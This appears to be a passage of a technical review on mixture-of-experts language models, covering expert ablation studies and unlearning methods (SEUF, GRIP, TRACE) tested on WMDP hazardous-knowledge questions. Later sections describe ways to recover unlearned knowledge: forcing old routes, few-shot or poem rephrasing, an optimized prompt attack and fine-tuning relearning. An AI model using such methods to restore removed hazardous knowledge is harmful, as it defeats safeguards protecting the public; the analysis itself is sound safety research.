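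The experiment shows that the models need these neurons, and that the losses depend on which neurons are removed, not how many. But Zhou and colleagues report scores only for the tasks that match the removed neurons. They do not report, for example, how well a model does at mathematics after losing its code neurons. The losses could therefore come from general damage, since neurons with large outputs in code may include many that the model needs for any text. At the 6.25% level, only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, and the ablation removed the shared ones too.

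The scores of zero also call for caution, because a working program requires a long series of correct tokens and general damage to the model can easily ruin it. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of neurons from Qwen3-30B, its HumanEval score also fell to almost zero. A better control would remove the same number of top neurons for a different subject.

The Chinese tests partly provide that control, because they compare two equally sized sets of important neurons. In Qwen3.5-35B, removing the top neurons for Chinese free text lowered C-Eval by about 8 points, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. If the neurons mainly stored knowledge of Chinese, removing either set should have lowered the score by a similar amount. Much of what the multiple-choice set contributes may be the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, in which case removing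 it would probably lower scores on English exams too.

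## Switching off experts in ordinary models

Whole experts would be easier to delete than scattered neurons, but deleting one is useful only if it holds something worth removing. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 intervened on whole experts in models that were not designed to have removable experts. Disabling experts usually changed very little, though in a few cases it severely damaged the model. One study made models lose single facts, but seldom in every language, and none of the four removed a model's knowledge of a whole subject.

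### What a removal test has to rule out

Suppose a researcher disables the 20 experts that the router most favours on virology text, and the model's score on virology questions falls from 60% to 45%. The drop means little unless disabling 20 random experts from the same layers lowers the score less. The layers should match because losing experts does far less damage in some layers than in others.

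Disabling random experts is a weak control on its own. A search for experts that are active on virology questions will also turn up experts that help with every question, for example by parsing the wording, and a random draw will mostly miss these. A stricter control is to run the same search on a different topic, disable the experts it finds, and ask the virology questions again. If the score falls as much as it did when the virology experts were disabled, the virology search found general-purpose experts.

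Tests on unrelated tasks are also necessary, since a model that loses arithmetic along with virology has become worse overall. The result also depends on how the expert is disabled. Lowering its routing score tests how well the next-ranked expert can replace it, whereas setting its output to zero leaves the token with fewer experts and measures what the expert contributed.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain experts" from "driver experts", which routing counts tend not to separate. Driver experts are those that causally influence the output.

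### Seven of a token's eight experts

In *From Observation to Intervention*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Engmann, Adriano and Giese measured how much individual tokens depend on their experts. In one experiment, they set the outputs of each token's highest-weighted experts to zero in one layer of OLMoE, starting with one expert and ending with seven of the eight. They did this at 500 token positions in Wikipedia text. The table gives the average rise in next-token loss, in natural-log units.

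| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 in average loss increases perplexity by about 9%, and a rise of 0.431 increases it by about 54%. The rise was very uneven across tokens. With seven experts switched off, the median rise was below 0.02 in every layer tested, including the last, so the typical token was barely affected. But in the last layer, one token in twenty had a rise of at least 2.6, meaning the model's probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about 14 or more. In the other layers, the 95th percentile was 0.71 or lower, which corresponds to a fall by a factor of about two at most.

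Engmann and colleagues describe this as redundancy, but the eight experts are probably not redundant with one another. They removed the seven with the highest weights and did not replace them, so only the lowest-weighted expert still contributed, and it is unlikely to have done the work of the other seven. A simpler explanation is that the typical token needs little from any single layer, since its vector continues along the residual stream and 15 other layers also work on it. No later layer can make up for a loss in the last one, which may be why the damage appears there. Engmann and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because in Qwen1.5-MoE the effect of one expert on the token's vector also grew about 40-fold from the first layer to the last, without a similar concentration of importance at the end. They left Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert running, which could have cushioned the loss.

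The experiment disables experts at one position and measures one prediction, so it can't show what a model would lose if the same experts were missing from every text. It also doesn't separate the results by subject. The median can be low even if the model loses a good deal of knowledge, because most tokens in running text are easy to guess and only a small share are facts such as names and dates. Such facts could be over-represented among the badly affected tokens in the last layer, but the paper doesn't identify those tokens.

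The main experiment tested whether routing statistics can predict which expert matters. Developers who shrink models often rank experts by such statistics and delete the lowest. Engmann and colleagues tried four: how often an expert runs, its average weight when it runs, the average size of its output, and how much that output varies. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they disabled the running expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. They did this in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The higher-ranked expert did not reliably matter more in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation.

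This is the most direct evidence so far that routing preference is a poor guide to the effect of removing an expert, but the check that the test could detect an effect is weaker than it looks. That check ranked experts by the router's weight for the specific token and found an effect in OLMoE's last layer, with a standardized difference of 0.231. Elsewhere, the paper discards any result on which its two statistical tests disagree, and it rejected a difference of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer for that reason. The OLMoE result should count as noise under the same rule, because it also misses the threshold on the second test (p = 0.019, where the paper requires 0.01). With only 200 positions per comparison, the test could also have missed modest real effects.

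### Facts that a model knows in some languages only

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (March 2026), Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn looked for the experts responsible for individual facts. Language models can often answer a question in one language but not in another, and their method uses this inconsistency. One of their questions asks which species people usually associate with the first stone tools. If a model answers "Homo habilis" in English and Bengali but gets it wrong in Romanian, the experts that were more active in English and Bengali are candidates for storing or retrieving that fact.

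They asked 783 difficult questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and kept those that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The models were GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each question the procedure runs as follows:

1. In each language, average each expert's routing weight over the whole text, including the prompt and the answer.
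2. Subtract the expert's average weight over all questions in that language, so that an expert for Bengali doesn't stand out merely because the question is in Bengali.
3. Compare the languages with correct answers to those with wrong ones, using a rank test (the Mann–Whitney test). An expert passes if its adjusted weights are significantly higher in the first group and the difference between the medians exceeds a minimum.
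4. Leave out the first and last few layers, which mostly handle language itself, and any expert that ranks among the busiest 1% on more than 5% of the questions.
5. Keep at most 25 experts.

This left an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B, about 0.3% of the total. The researchers disabled these experts all at once by giving them the lowest score in their layer, then asked the question again in every language. They also ran both stricter controls, disabling random experts in one and experts that the procedure had picked for a different question in the other.

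| Experts disabled | GLM-4.5-Air: right answers lost | GLM-4.5-Air: wrong answers corrected | Qwen3-30B: right answers lost | Qwen3-30B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Chosen for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random, same number | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The percentages are based on different totals, because the models started with many more wrong answers than right ones. With the question's own experts switched off, GLM-4.5-Air lost about 1,820 correct answers and gained about 270. With another question's experts switched off, it lost about 280 and gained about 260, almost no net change. The damage was therefore specific to the question, which is the best evidence in the four studies that particular experts matter for particular knowledge. The researchers adjusted the cutoff in step 4 partly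 by looking at the result for other questions' experts, which may slightly exaggerate the contrast.

Removing a fact from the model altogether was much harder. Only 69 of 381 facts (18%) became unanswerable in every language in GLM-4.5-Air, and 38 of 325 (12%) in Qwen3-30B. Bandarkar and colleagues did not fine-tune the altered models to see whether the facts came back, so even these facts may not be permanently removed.

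The method also works only if the model answers incorrectly in some languages, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. When the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, disabling the chosen experts was markedly less effective. Models probably know facts that appear in many textbooks most robustly, so standard virology would be among the harder subjects for a developer to remove this way.

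It is also unclear what the chosen experts do. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that an expert could support some step in retrieving a fact without storing it. Correct answers in different languages also have similar content, and sometimes the same words, which the wrong answers lack. The averaging in step 1 may therefore pick out some experts that process the words "Homo habilis" once the model has started to write them. Disabling those experts would spoil the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. The researchers also tried raising the chosen experts' scores in all languages, but this didn't help the model answer.

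### From one fact to many

Bandarkar and colleagues report that most of the experts they found for a question were unique to that question, and that these experts were spread fairly evenly over the layers. The uniqueness is plausible within one dataset but can hardly be true across all three. In GLM-4.5-Air, the method made about 7,800 selections for the 381 questions. The layers it searched contain 4,480 experts, of which it excluded about 300, so it selected each eligible expert almost twice on average.

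Disabling 20 experts does little harm to other questions because each layer runs only 8 of its 128 experts per token. Under an even load, the 20 missing experts would affect only about 1.25 of the 360 expert runs that an average token receives. Removing a whole subject instead of one fact could involve a large part of the middle layers, since a subject might include a few hundred facts with 20 experts each. Neither control tests this, since both disable one question's worth of experts at a time.

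### Three experts that the whole model depends on

At the other extreme are experts whose removal damages everything. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched for experts that occasionally produce extremely large output values, and found a handful in each model: three of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B, two of 1,782 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and one of 256 in Mixtral. They call them super experts. Disabling them had the following effect on nine benchmarks of reading, reasoning and knowledge:

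| Model | Average accuracy, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without extended reasoning | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 |

Disabling the same number of random experts, whether from the whole model or from the same layers, changed the averages by less than half a point. With their super experts disabled, models that reason at length repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. On five harder benchmarks, Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode fell from an average of 69.4 to 4.0, and DeepSeek-R1, which has ten super experts, five of them shared, fell from 75.6 to 1.8.

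The damage comes from disrupted attention. In Qwen3-30B, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text. The three experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3, each add enormous values in turn to that token's vector. Later attention layers then direct most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Attention weights have to add up to one, and Su and colleagues show that the first token passes on only a small vector, so attention to it has little effect. Without the super experts, attention to the first token dropped by about 90%, and that attention shifted to other tokens.

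The same experts stood out regardless of subject, on English, Chinese, mathematics, code, legal and medical text, and in both the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B. Their crucial effect occurs on only one token per text, so counting how often experts run on medical text would not reveal their importance.

Super experts show why a removal test needs many unrelated tasks. Removing the three super experts in Qwen3-30B, one of which is expert 68 in layer 1, cut the GSM8K score by more than half but cut the score on ARC-easy, a set of elementary science questions, by only 4%. The GSM8K score probably fell more because a solution requires many correct steps in a row, while ARC-easy requires choosing one of a few answers. A researcher who measured only these two tasks would have concluded that the three were mathematics experts.

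### Turning experts up instead of off

In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Findings of the ACL), Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude that such experts do exist. They examined ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters, including OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE, Qwen3-Next and both sizes of gpt-oss. Their experiment boosts experts rather than removing them.

To find an expert for mathematics, they run mathematics questions through the model and estimate from gradients how much each token matters to the loss. The most important 15% to 50% of tokens count as domain-specific ($\mathcal{S}$) and the rest as common ($\mathcal{C}$). Expert $e$ then gets the score

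$$g(e) = P(e \mid \mathcal{D})\,\big[P(\mathcal{S} \mid e) - P(\mathcal{C} \mid e)\big]$$

where $P(e \mid \mathcal{D})$ is how often the expert runs on mathematics text, and the bracket is the share of its tokens that are domain-specific minus the share that are common. They multiply the routing weight of the top-scoring expert by three and test the model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All ten models improved, by between 3% and 45%.

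The score is calculated without comparing mathematics with any other domain. A token counts as domain-specific if it matters to the loss, which might be true of "not" or "which" in a question on any subject. An expert that processes such words everywhere could therefore be identified as the mathematics expert, the law expert and the biology expert. The formula can also produce odd rankings when few tokens count as domain-specific. With a cutoff of 15%, an expert that runs on 30% of tokens, 40% of them domain-specific, clearly favors important tokens. But it scores 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.06, which ranks it below an expert that never runs and scores 0.

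Do and colleagues did not compare their results with boosting a random expert or one they had found for another subject. Some of their other results suggest that the subject has little to do with the gains. On chemistry questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.2% originally and 79.2% after they boosted its supposed chemistry experts. But it also scored 78.0% with RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts associated with reasoning in general, and 79.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Something unrelated to chemistry, such as unfinished answers, was probably holding the original score down, since three such different methods are unlikely to have supplied the same missing knowledge. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained only one or two points in each of four subjects.

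One table in the paper comes close to a removal test. It covers 20 supposed biology experts in gpt-oss-20b, whose weights the researchers multiplied by different factors.

| Factor | Accuracy on biology |
|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 76.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 50 | 68.0% |

Reducing the 20 experts' weights to a tenth did not lower the model's biology score, though it should have if those experts held knowledge the model needed for biology. The paper does not say whether the factor applies before or after the softmax. If it applies before, a factor of 0.1 weakens an expert with a positive score but helps one with a negative score, so the test is not clean. Boosting the top 5 or top 10 experts instead of the top 20 made the model worse than the original.

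The paper therefore shows that changing a few routing weights can improve benchmark scores, but not that a model has mathematics experts that could be switched off to remove its mathematical ability.

### Why removal does too little or too much

Removal often fails because a model can reach the same result in several ways. If either of two experts can supply a fact, disabling only one changes nothing, so testing one expert at a time makes both look unimportant, although disabling both removes the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that models have many such routes, because disabling experts sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. That evidence is weak, since disabling random experts had the same effect and a model's answers vary by one or two percent between runs. The facts that survived in some other language are better evidence. The router's replacements also help preserve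 knowledge, because the experts ranked next for a token have probably processed similar tokens in training.

Switching off more experts eventually overcomes the redundancy, but by then the list is likely to include experts that do other work. An expert that helps with virology almost certainly helps with something else, given its quota of tokens and the mixture of triggers that Lasy and colleagues found, so each additional expert switched off impairs other abilities too. The list may also include experts needed for nearly all text. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that in one layer of OLMoE, routing weight on exam questions had a Gini coefficient of 0.91 (0 means that all experts have equal weight, and 1 that one expert has all of it). The coefficient would have been 0.875 if eight of the 64 experts had shared all the weight equally. Searching for the experts with the most weight on virology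 questions would therefore return largely the same few experts as searching for those with the most weight on law questions.

Better selection can reduce the collateral damage, as the filters in the cross-lingual study did by excluding the busiest experts, but it is limited to the experts that training has produced. During ordinary training, a model lowers its loss by using any expert that helps predict a sentence about viruses, including experts that also handle recipes or French verbs. The loss does not penalize the model for learning the same fact in two places, or for using the experts that learned it to process other text.

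## SEUF: unlearning confined to one expert

Switching off an expert leaves its weights unchanged, but most unlearning methods train the model further until it does badly on the chosen material. Until late 2024, researchers had developed these methods almost entirely on dense models. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and on two dense models for comparison, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

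All four methods start from a *forget set*, text containing the knowledge to remove. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on that text. Gradient difference does the same while training normally on a *retain set* of other text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes the probability of the forget text below its probability under the original model. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal vectors on forget text towards a random direction and keeps its vectors on retain text near their original values.

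### The pilot study

Zhuang and colleagues measured forgetting on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP and general ability on MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on both. For a similar amount of forgetting, the sparse models mostly lost far more general ability than the dense ones. To rule out a poor choice of trainable weights, the researchers repeated gradient ascent with only the experts or only the routers free to change:

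| Weights free to change | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Experts and routers | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |

MMLU fell by 21 to 30 points in every case. Gradient ascent has no retain set to protect other abilities, which could explain some of its drop, but gradient difference has one and still left Qwen1.5-MoE with an MMLU score of 29.7.

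The last row shows that a model can score at chance without having lost the knowledge being tested. Training changed only the routers, so the knowledge stored in the experts was intact, and putting the old routers back would have restored the original model exactly.

### How unlearning changes the route

Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts ran on the forget set during gradient ascent. The overlap with the original model's choices fell steadily while the training loss improved. They explain the damage as follows:

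1. Training changes some weights, and this changes the token vectors that later layers receive.
2. The routers in those layers score the changed vectors and pick different experts, even if the routers themselves are frozen.
3. The newly chosen experts, which hold little of the target knowledge, now process the forget text and receive the updates. The experts that do hold it receive none, because they no longer run.
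4. The training loss keeps improving, while the wrong experts lose what they had been doing for other text.

The routers-only row doesn't fit step 4. No expert lost anything in that experiment, yet general ability fell as far as in the others, so the damage must have come from sending ordinary text to the wrong experts.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, measured this second kind of damage on Qwen3-30B. They used Jaccard similarity to compare the experts chosen for retain text before and after unlearning. On WMDP, the similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the method, so only about three to five of each token's eight experts stayed the same. Freezing the routers during RMU raised the similarity from 0.43 to 0.57, but MMLU accuracy fell from 35% to 32%, so keeping somewhat more of the original routes did not by itself protect the model.

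### Choosing the expert and holding the router to it

SEUF stands for Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework. It wraps around any of the four methods and begins by scoring every expert on a sample of the forget set:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t \in d} g_i(t)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the sample of texts, $|D|$ is the number of texts, $|d|$ is the number of tokens in text $d$, and $g_i(t)$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ on token $t$, or zero if the expert does not run. The score is the expert's average weight within each text, averaged over the texts. A sample of 100,000 tokens gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with 94% of each layer's top six experts in common.

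SEUF then picks the single highest-scoring expert in the whole model, freezes everything except that expert and its router, and runs the unlearning method with an extra *anchor loss*:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i} (g_i - a_i)^2$$

The target $a_i$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. If four experts have routing probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the chosen expert, the loss is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.5. If the first expert's probability dropped to 0.1 and the others each had 0.3, the loss would be 1.08. The term therefore penalizes shifts in routing probability away from the chosen expert.

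A weakness of the scoring step is that it measures how much an expert runs on the forget set without subtracting how much it runs on everything else. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, point out that this tends to select general-purpose experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues found nearly the same top experts for every exam subject in several models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of SEUF's two main test models.

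### Results with one expert

Each cell gives the score without SEUF and then with it.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 → 29.9 | 33.9 → 50.1 | 31.5 → 51.0 |
| Gradient difference | 29.6 → 24.5 | 29.7 → 53.0 | 39.3 → 49.0 |
| NPO | 34.5 → 32.0 | 46.1 → 54.7 | 47.0 → 47.9 |
| RMU | 26.1 → 25.4 | 35.6 → 53.5 | 45.4 → 54.2 |

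SEUF kept far more general ability in most cases, though the models still lost 1 to 10 points on MMLU. It did so by changing 0.06% of the weights, about 8.6 million of Qwen1.5-MoE's 14.3 billion. On RWKU, which tests recall of facts about real celebrities, SEUF reduced scores from starting values of 0.42 and 0.54 to nearly zero in most runs. In Mixtral, whose experts are much larger, SEUF changed 0.41% of the weights. Mixtral's WMDP score fell from 52.3% to 26.1%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.9% to 63.6%.

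The two smaller models started only 17 and 13 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions, which leaves little room to measure forgetting. The biology questions are a better test, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran SEUF on them in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. Qwen1.5-MoE's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.4% to 26.7%, and its MMLU score was 49.2% afterward.

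Most of the benefit seems to come from restricting the update, and little from the anchor loss. On RWKU with gradient ascent, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 54.4% on MMLU without the anchor loss and 54.9% with it, and forgetting was complete in both cases. However, plain gradient ascent did only mild damage in that setting, so the anchor loss may matter more elsewhere.

### One expert or several

Zhuang and colleagues also edited more experts, training each version to a similar level of forgetting. The table gives MMLU accuracy.

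| Experts edited | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| Top 6 in one layer | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| Top 6 across layers | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| Top 1 plus the shared experts | 35.5 | 24.5 |

The SEUF paper concludes that editing one expert works best, and suggests that updates in different layers interfere with each other more than updates within one layer. The second column contradicts that explanation, because spreading the six experts across layers worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE.

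The SEUF paper's own comparison with ESFT also weakens the case for confining unlearning to a single expert. ESFT selects the top experts in every layer and changes about 3% of the weights. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it scored 51.1% on MMLU, the same as SEUF. When Xie and colleagues reran the methods, ESFT beat SEUF by 4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and 5.5 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Zhu and colleagues offer a better account of why a single expert can look best. Their method, GRIP, blocks any router update that would change which experts retain text uses. If $\Delta_j$ is the update to expert $j$'s router row, they require $\Delta_j \cdot x = 0$ for retain vectors $x$ on which expert $j$ ran. On other retain vectors the expert's score may rise, but not far enough to enter the top $k$. They then tested both this hard constraint and a penalty like SEUF's, with one expert or all experts free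 to change, using RMU on Qwen3-30B:

| Control on the router | Experts updated | WMDP | MMLU | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (SEUF) | One | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| Penalty | All | 26 | 47 | 0.88 |
| Hard constraint | One | 27 | 60 | 0.96 |
| Hard constraint (GRIP) | All | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |

Editing one expert was better only under the penalty. When the routes were held fixed, editing all the experts preserved more general ability. "One expert is enough" therefore looks like a result about limiting side effects, and it is weak evidence that the knowledge was stored in one expert.

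### Where the knowledge was

Editing one expert can make a model fail on a subject even if that expert never stored the knowledge. Each expert's output is added to the residual stream that all later layers read, so training can make one expert output a vector that disrupts those layers whenever cybersecurity text appears. RMU's training objective is close to this. The facts could still be stored in the other 99.94% of the weights.

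Two of SEUF's experiments favour this reading. In one, Zhuang and colleagues took the top expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and edited each one alone, to the same level of forgetting on RWKU. Five of these experts, with scores from 0.21 down to 0.09, gave almost identical MMLU results, between 54.4% and 54.9%. The celebrity facts can't have been stored solely in each of the five. Each expert may be one step in recalling the facts, or may just be well placed to disrupt the recall. Experts with lower scores were poor targets, and editing one with a score of 0.06 cut MMLU to 23.6%, which is below chance.

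The other experiment applied RMU to a random expert instead of the selected one. The choice clearly mattered in Qwen1.5-MoE, where WMDP fell to 25.4% with the selected expert but only to 35.1% with a random one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP fell slightly further with a random expert (27.2%) than with the selected one (28.6%), even though a random expert is unlikely to have held the model's knowledge of cyberattacks. Using the random expert also lowered MMLU by 2.4 more points.

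Deleting the edited expert would help distinguish between the two explanations. The model would still be unable to answer if the knowledge had been in the expert's original weights, but it should recover many of the answers if the edit works by disruption. Zhuang and colleagues did not run this test, although anyone with the edited weights could. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has fewer than 1,800 experts, and switching them off one at a time would take little compute.

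Zhu and colleagues tested for knowledge left in experts that the router had stopped using. They took forget questions whose routes had changed and forced the edited model to run the experts that the original model would have chosen. This raised WMDP accuracy from 26% to 37% after ordinary RMU, from 25% to 33% after SEUF, and from 24% to 27% after GRIP. The forced scores cover only the questions with changed routes, while the starting scores appear to cover all the forget questions, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. The measured recovery probably underestimates what remains, because the forced experts receive vectors that the earlier edits have already distorted.

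Ordinary prompting also brought some of the knowledge back. Adding five example questions or rephrasing the question as a poem raised the SEUF model to 33% and 34%, respectively, compared with 28% and 29% for GRIP. Zhuang and colleagues had found SEUF robust to a seemingly stronger attack, which optimized prompts over 5,000 steps to make the model begin its reply with a phrase agreeing to answer. The score stayed at 0.01 under that attack. However, the attack targets a model's reluctance to answer, so it is weak evidence about facts that the model can no longer reach.

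### Protecting the edited experts

Xie and colleagues trace the collateral damage to a different cause. An expert learns from the retain set only when retain tokens reach it. If an expert runs on a fraction $p^f$ of forget tokens and $p^r$ of retain tokens, its update under gradient difference is

$$-p^f\,\bar g^f + \lambda\, p^r\,\bar g^r$$

where $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients over the tokens it processes and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain loss. An expert that runs on 40% of hazardous text and 5% of Wikipedia text is pushed to forget eight times as strongly as it is protected, if the average gradients are equally large and $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 8 would balance that expert but overprotect one that runs equally often on both.

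The TRACE method edits every expert that runs unusually often on the forget set and gives more weight to the retain tokens that pass through those experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it left WMDP scores at 27.5% for cybersecurity and 26.6% for biology, while MMLU fell from 59.5% to 58.2%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU fell from 56.7% to 55.4%. Most of the gain came from restricting the edit to the selected experts, which alone raised Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score from 23.0% to 57.3%. Plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE when its retain set contained harmless biology and cybersecurity text. This is some evidence that the experts used for hazardous text also process a good deal of harmless text in the same fields.

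### Relearning

Related work edits single facts rather than removing a whole subject. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) calculates new weights for each expert directly, without gradient training. *MoEEdit* (2026) is designed to make edits that leave the routing stable.

The SEUF, GRIP and TRACE papers don't include a relearning test. Forcing the old route is a weaker test because it changes no weights, and a low score on it doesn't rule out fast relearning. The omission matters because fine-tuning often undoes unlearning, sometimes even with unrelated text, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes. Jin and colleagues do test relearning, but for a method that deletes experts. They object that approaches like SEUF overwrite weights inside experts that the released model keeps. SEUF may be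 especially easy to reverse, because someone would have to repair or bypass only one expert.

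## EMO: pretraining with one pool of experts per document

Unlearning methods such as SEUF start from a finished model, so they have to work with whatever expert specialization training produced. EMO, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Berkeley released in May 2026, changes pretraining instead. Wang and colleagues wanted users to be able to save memory by loading only the experts needed for, say, medical questions. Their goal was smaller deployments, but a model that kept medical knowledge in a known group of experts would also be a natural candidate for unlearning.

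### How a document gets its pool

Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. A document's boundaries, which a training corpus normally records anyway, can therefore stand in for a subject label. During EMO's training, all the tokens of a document have to choose their experts from one shared pool, and the router's own scores determine the pool. In each layer, the training program averages the router's probabilities over the $|D|$ tokens of document $D$:

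$$\bar p_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} p_i(x_t)$$

The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool $S_D$. Each token then runs its $k$ highest-scoring experts within the pool:

$$\mathcal{T}_t = \underset{i \in S_D}{\text{top-}k}\;\, p_i(x_t)$$

If $d$ equals the total number of experts, this is ordinary top-k routing.

Suppose a layer has six experts, a pool of three and two experts per token, and the document is "The virus replicates", with these routing probabilities:

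| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| virus | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| replicates | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Without a pool, "The" would run experts 5 and 6. The averages put experts 1, 2 and 5 in the pool, so "The" runs experts 5 and 1, and expert 6 learns nothing from this document. Over many medical documents, the experts that handle "virus" also learn to handle articles and commas in medical text, so together they can process a whole sentence. In an ordinary model, the tokens of one sentence use so many different experts that a small subset usually lacks some that the sentence needs.

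The pool is chosen using an average over the whole document, so the experts available for the first word depend on all the later words. Expert choice routing also leaks information about later words, but the leak here is much smaller. Choosing 32 of 128 experts reveals at most about 100 bits per layer for the entire document, and most of that is probably about the subject. Still, the full model doesn't have this information when it generates text.

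### Random pool sizes and global balancing

A model trained with one pool size works best at that size, as the shared-expert comparison showed for pools of 32. When Wang and colleagues drew the pool size $d$ at random between 8 and 128 during training, accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.6% to 38.1% with all the experts and from 29.6% to 33.7% with only eight. With 32 experts, it barely changed. Sampling from this range makes the constraint fairly loose, because the average pool has 68 experts, more than half of the layer, and only about a fifth of pools have 32 or fewer.

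The pool rule also conflicts with balancing over a micro-batch, which Qiu and colleagues showed pushes the model to spread text on one subject across all the experts. Wang and colleagues therefore adopted the Qwen team's global balancing loss. It reduced the sudden gradient spikes that EMO had with micro-batch balancing, which is evidence that it makes training more stable. This comparison doesn't show how well the experts would have divided by subject with micro-batch balancing.

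### Full-model performance

The final model has 128 experts per layer and runs eight of them per token, so 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and training data. They also tuned the standard model's learning rate and balancing weight, which makes the comparison fairer.

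The EMO paper reports that EMO with all its experts matches the standard model. EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five benchmark suites, so the pool rule may hurt performance slightly, but there is too little data to be sure. If the two models were equally good and each suite were an independent coin flip, EMO would score lower on at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

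The main experiment tests whether the experts a model uses most in a subject area are sufficient for that area. Wang and colleagues grouped MMLU's subjects into 17 categories, such as law, physics and health, and used MMLU-Pro's own 14. In each category, they kept the experts the router used most on 40% of the questions, discarded the others, and tested the reduced model on the remaining 60%. For GSM8K, they selected experts using its training problems. The table gives EMO's accuracy.

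| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GSM8K, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 27.1 |
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 27.8 |

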